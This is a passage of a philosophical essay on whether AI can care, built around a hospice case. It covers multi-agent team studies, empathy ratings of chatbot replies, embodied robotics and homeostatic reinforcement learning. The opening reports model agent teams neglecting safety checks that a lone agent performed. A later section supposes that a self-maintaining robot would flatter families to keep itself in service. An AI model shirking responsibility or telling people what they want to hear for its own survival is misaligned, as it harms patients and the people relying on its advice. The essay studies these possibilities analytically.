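| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
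| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder whose job was to make the whole system safe and who could change anyone's work. Having agents review one another didn't reliably help, and the gain from the group chat could have been chance. The document worked differently, by making the agents more cautious about their own parts. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams fell only 3 points short of a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well.

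These results bear on care because the same model behaved more responsibly when it worked alone, even though whatever it does or doesn't care about had not changed. The difference was whose job it was to look for problems. Part of taking responsibility therefore consists of checking, noticing and stepping in, and a machine can do all three when someone gives it the role. People who care also walk past problems that seem to belong to someone else. But nobody can sensibly blame the safety lead if it lets patients die, so the arrangement produces responsible behaviour without anyone in the team who can answer for it.

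### The same words under another name

The daughter partly wants comfort from the nurse, and models are good at writing comforting things. In a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, health professionals compared doctors' answers to 195 medical questions on an online forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies, so the comparison probably overstates ChatGPT's advantage.

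Matan Rubin and colleagues found in 2025 that people's response to a reply also depends on who they think wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional experiences and received supportive replies. A model had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that the supposed person had used AI rated the replies lower. Some people were willing to wait for a human reply rather than get a model's immediately.

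Prejudice against machines might explain part of this. But the label made the most difference to replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and less to those that only showed understanding. That pattern makes sense if people take "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as information about how the writer feels. When the nurse writes it, the daughter learns that someone else is affected by her father's illness, which she may not learn from the same sentence written by a model. A suggestion to ask about a short break from the treatment doesn't depend on the writer's feelings, so changing the label should reduce its value less. The studies are therefore good evidence that people want care from whoever comforts them, but weak evidence that advice is worse without it.

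### Decisions people may want to keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote DOCTOR, accepted in 1976 that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. His objection never depended on what machines can't do. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*. He granted that they might sometimes reach the correct decision, but on a basis that no human being should accept. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was willing to consider a computer with a sense of itself "a kind of animal", but still wanted to reserve some acts of thought for people.

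This position doesn't predict that models will fail, so better models can't refute it, but it also needs a separate defence. One defence is that a person facing prison or death is owed a decision by someone who could face the same punishment. That is a serious consideration, though a defendant might gladly give that up for a lower risk of wrongful conviction.

The Vatican took a similar position in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025. It holds that only a human being is a moral agent who exercises freedom and accepts the consequences, and that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with people. Its account of the person is religious, but many secular doctors would accept the rule about treatment decisions.

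The same question arises for whole societies. People can welcome an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and still insist on governing themselves.

Treatment in a hospice falls between governing and driving, and the father has the best claim to decide. His daughter can ask a model what she should raise with him without taking that decision from him. If the hospice stopped his treatment on the model's verdict without asking him, it would wrong him even if the verdict was right, and just as much if the verdict came from the nurse.

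## Whether a body or self-maintenance would answer the objection

Engineers could put the daughter's model into a robot that sits by her father's bed, sees him push his lunch away and feels how cold his hands are. Critics of language models disagree about whether this would help. It should help if the model lacks only interaction with the things its words describe, as Harnad thinks, but not if it also needs to have something to lose. Coelho Mollo and Millière would expect little to change, because they hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer.

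### Robots that run on language models

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in 2023. Google started with a language model that could also take in images and trained it on records of more than 130,000 robot tasks, such as opening drawers and picking things up. Workers had steered 13 robots through these tasks by remote control over 17 months.

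RT-2 treated movement as more text to predict. It received a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and answered with a string of numbers that set the position and angle of the robot's gripper and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated. The robot took the can to a photograph of Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot training data. The model had learned from the internet what she looks like and connected this to the right motion.

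Newer systems often split the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a design in which one model plans the job and calls on tools, then hands the movement to another. Google DeepMind released a new movement model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot used such a pair on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. The company did not say how many attempts this covered.

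Other tasks are harder. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, where the earlier model had failed every time. Barandiaran and Almendros, writing before these results, thought it was too early to judge robots of this kind.

Harnad says people ground their first words by doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, and a robot that picks the right bracket out of a bin does this. But he also wants learners to be corrected by the results of their own actions, as the castaway was by the poisonous mushrooms. RT-2 learned largely from movements that people chose, much as a chatbot learns from sentences that people wrote. A robot that practised alone and learned from dropping things would meet his condition better.

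### What the senses add to a model's words

RT-2 shows that knowledge from the internet can improve a robot's movements, but there is little evidence that moving an arm improves a model's answers. Studies of word ratings suggest that pictures help a model with how things look but not much with how people move.

Practice with a body might fill that gap, but general models are becoming good at controlling robots without much of it. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did well enough that robotics researchers began asking whether general models would replace specially trained ones.

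In the hospice case, the more important limit is that a camera shows the father only from outside. A model that spent a year sorting brackets with a robot arm would learn nothing about nausea from it, because the arm has no stomach. The camera could still help a great deal by showing the untouched lunch that the daughter forgot to mention. That would give the model better evidence about how ill he feels, though it might weigh the evidence exactly as before.

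### Tools and files as a body

An AI agent working on a computer already has something like senses and hands. It reads a file, changes it, runs the program and sees the result. It uses notes to carry its plans from one day to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros count digital interfaces as a kind of embodiment, along with the model's training text and the hardware that runs it, but they deny that models have sensorimotor or biological bodies.

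The idea has a precedent in the theory of the extended mind, the theory that thinking can take place partly in things outside the body, such as a notebook. *Extended Life* (Di Paolo, 2010) describes the philosopher Michael Wheeler's objection to combining this theory with enactivism. According to Wheeler, enactivists think mind extends only as far as life, and life stops at the organism's membrane, so a notebook can't be part of a mind. Di Paolo agrees that the theories conflict but thinks Wheeler gives the wrong reasons.

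An agent's digital workplace counts as its body if a body is whatever a system senses and acts through, but not if a body is something the system must maintain in order to exist. Deleting the agent's notes would make it worse at its job, but its weights would be unharmed and other copies of the model would keep running.

Robot bodies can be replaceable too. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a version of the model small enough to run on the robot itself can adapt to a new robot from fewer than 200 examples. A body that a system can exchange this easily gives it little to protect.

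### What enactivists would ask engineers to build

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that a system needs sensors and motors to have a point of view, but that these are not enough. They borrow Jonas's example of a torpedo that detects its target and steers toward it. Unlike an organism, which exists only as long as it stays active, the torpedo still exists when its steering is off.

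Adding a number called "hunger" would not turn the torpedo into an organism. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that stood for hunger and thirst and influenced what it did. In their view, only the people watching could take those inputs for needs. They therefore propose two design principles:

| Principle | What the system must do | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive autonomy | Produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing | A robot that is the same machine switched on or off |
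| Adaptivity | Regulate its dealings with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive | A system that stays within its limits only by luck |

A system could satisfy the adaptivity principle with limits somebody else chose. Froese and Ziemke describe an imaginary robot that roams a table and must neither stop nor fall off. If its designers also required it to stay on the left half, crossing the middle would count as a failure but make no difference to the robot. The limits are the system's own only if they come from its constitutive autonomy, that is, from what it must do to go on existing.

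Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI because engineers can't build it into an agent directly. They would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. Artificial evolution, in which software breeds designs and keeps the best, doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to specify what competes. Froese and Ziemke admit that having to maintain itself does not logically guarantee that a system has a point of view. They ask readers to judge the idea by how well it unifies their theory, which will not persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

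### Machines with needs

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, whose theory of bodily markers came up earlier, suggest a project that engineers could start on sooner: building machines whose overriding goal is to keep themselves in working order. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers often define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. Their machines would be modelled on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and so on within limits compatible with life. They draw on research into soft robots, some of which has produced electronic skins that detect and locate damage. They hope such machines would have equivalents to feelings, which would guide them as hunger and pain guide animals.

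Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply mathematics for this kind of goal. An animal or machine has an internal state H and a set point H*, the state it should be in. Its drive, D, is the distance between them. With a single variable, the simplest version is:

D(H) = |H* − H|

The reward for an action is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

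r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Take a robot whose battery lasts longest at 80% charge. Each visit to the charger adds 20 points:

| Charge before and after | Drive before and after | Reward | Reward if drive is distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 40 to 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 60 to 80 | 20 to 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 80 to 100 | 0 to 20 | −20 | −400 |

The same charge is worth having at 60% and harmful at 80%. The last column also makes it worth more when the battery is lower, as food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin get this effect from their general formula, which covers any number of variables:

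D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here n must be greater than m, and m greater than 1. With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2 give the square of the distance.

Simply adding up the rewards would be a mistake, because the sum depends only on where a robot starts and finishes. Suppose one robot goes from 60% to 80% charge and stays there, earning 20 and then 0. Another runs down from 60% to 20% before charging to 80%, earning −40 and then 60. Both total 20, although the second robot came much closer to running out. If a reward one step later counts for only nine tenths as much, the first robot still gets 20, but the second gets −40 + 0.9 × 60 = 14. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting of this kind, earning the most reward is equivalent to staying closest to the set point over time.

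Their theory also explains how animals counter a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded only for reducing its drive learned to do the same. This is close to the adaptivity that Di Paolo found missing from the enclosure on the grid. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the method to deep neural networks, the family to which language models belong.

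### Whose set point it is

An enactivist will object that a person chose the robot's battery target of 80. On this view, the robot pursues the target as a torpedo pursues a ship, and the target matters only to whoever wanted the battery to last.

But the nurse did not choose a body temperature of 37 degrees either. Evolution set it, so if a set point from elsewhere disqualifies the robot, it should disqualify her too. Froese and Ziemke can't easily reply that evolution is different from a designer, because they count limits set by artificial evolution as external, and their test for life concerns how a system is organized now, whatever its history. By that test, it shouldn't matter who chose the robot's set point of 80.

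A better objection is that the robot's set point need not be related to its survival. If an engineer changed the number to 30, the robot would hold its battery at 30% and do perfectly by the formula. If the nurse's body held its temperature at 43 degrees, she would soon die, however well it did so. Her set point has to fit the chemistry that keeps her alive. Engineers could narrow this difference by building a machine that would break down permanently if it regulated itself badly, and Man and Damasio's proposal is a step toward this. The designers would still have chosen the materials, but the materials would then determine which set points the machine could survive.

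*Living systems* argues that the way organisms and their surroundings affect each other does not justify speaking of an organism's own purposes. If that is right, the bacterium has no more purpose of its own than the robot, and enactivists need some other way to tell them apart.

### What a living machine would have to show

A synthetic cell might avoid the problem of the designer's set point. To satisfy Froese and Ziemke, it would have to produce the parts that produce it, including the catalyst that the 1974 simulation provided, and fall apart when it stopped working. Researchers could also slowly reduce its supply of raw material and see whether it changed its activity before its membrane failed. Self-production might matter little without this ability to adjust. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart have described a simple chemical system that they think produces itself but has nothing worth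 calling sensation or action.

Even a complete success would produce something roughly like a bacterium, which could not advise anyone on the father's treatment. The more interesting case is a language model in a body that it has to maintain and could lose. Enactivists would have to grant that such a machine had something at stake. But it would need charge, cool circuits and undamaged skin, and lacking any of these is not much like being unable to face dinner.

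A machine with several needs might learn something general about need from its own case. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a strong need of one kind reduces the reward from satisfying another, so a very thirsty animal gets less out of food. Likewise, constant nausea may spoil the visits that the father used to enjoy. But patients have often written about this effect, so a model with no needs can take it into account too.

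Self-maintenance would also give the machine a conflict of interest. A robot that must stay in service to survive has a reason to tell families what they want to hear. The nurse has her own interests too, but she also cares about her patients, and a drive to keep a battery charged doesn't produce that care. Engineers would have to add concern for the father separately. If they could do that, it isn't clear why the machine would first need a drive to maintain itself.

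Researchers could test whether a body or self-maintenance would answer the objection by training three copies of a model. The first would be trained in a robot that has to keep itself running. The second would be trained on the same robot's recorded images, sensor readings and movements, but would have nothing to maintain. The third would get only text. All three would then advise on hospice cases full of signs that nurses notice but seldom write down. If both copies with sensory training beat the text-only copy by the same margin, the text-only copy had lacked perception. The result would support enactivists only if the copy trained in the robot did better than the copy trained on its recordings.
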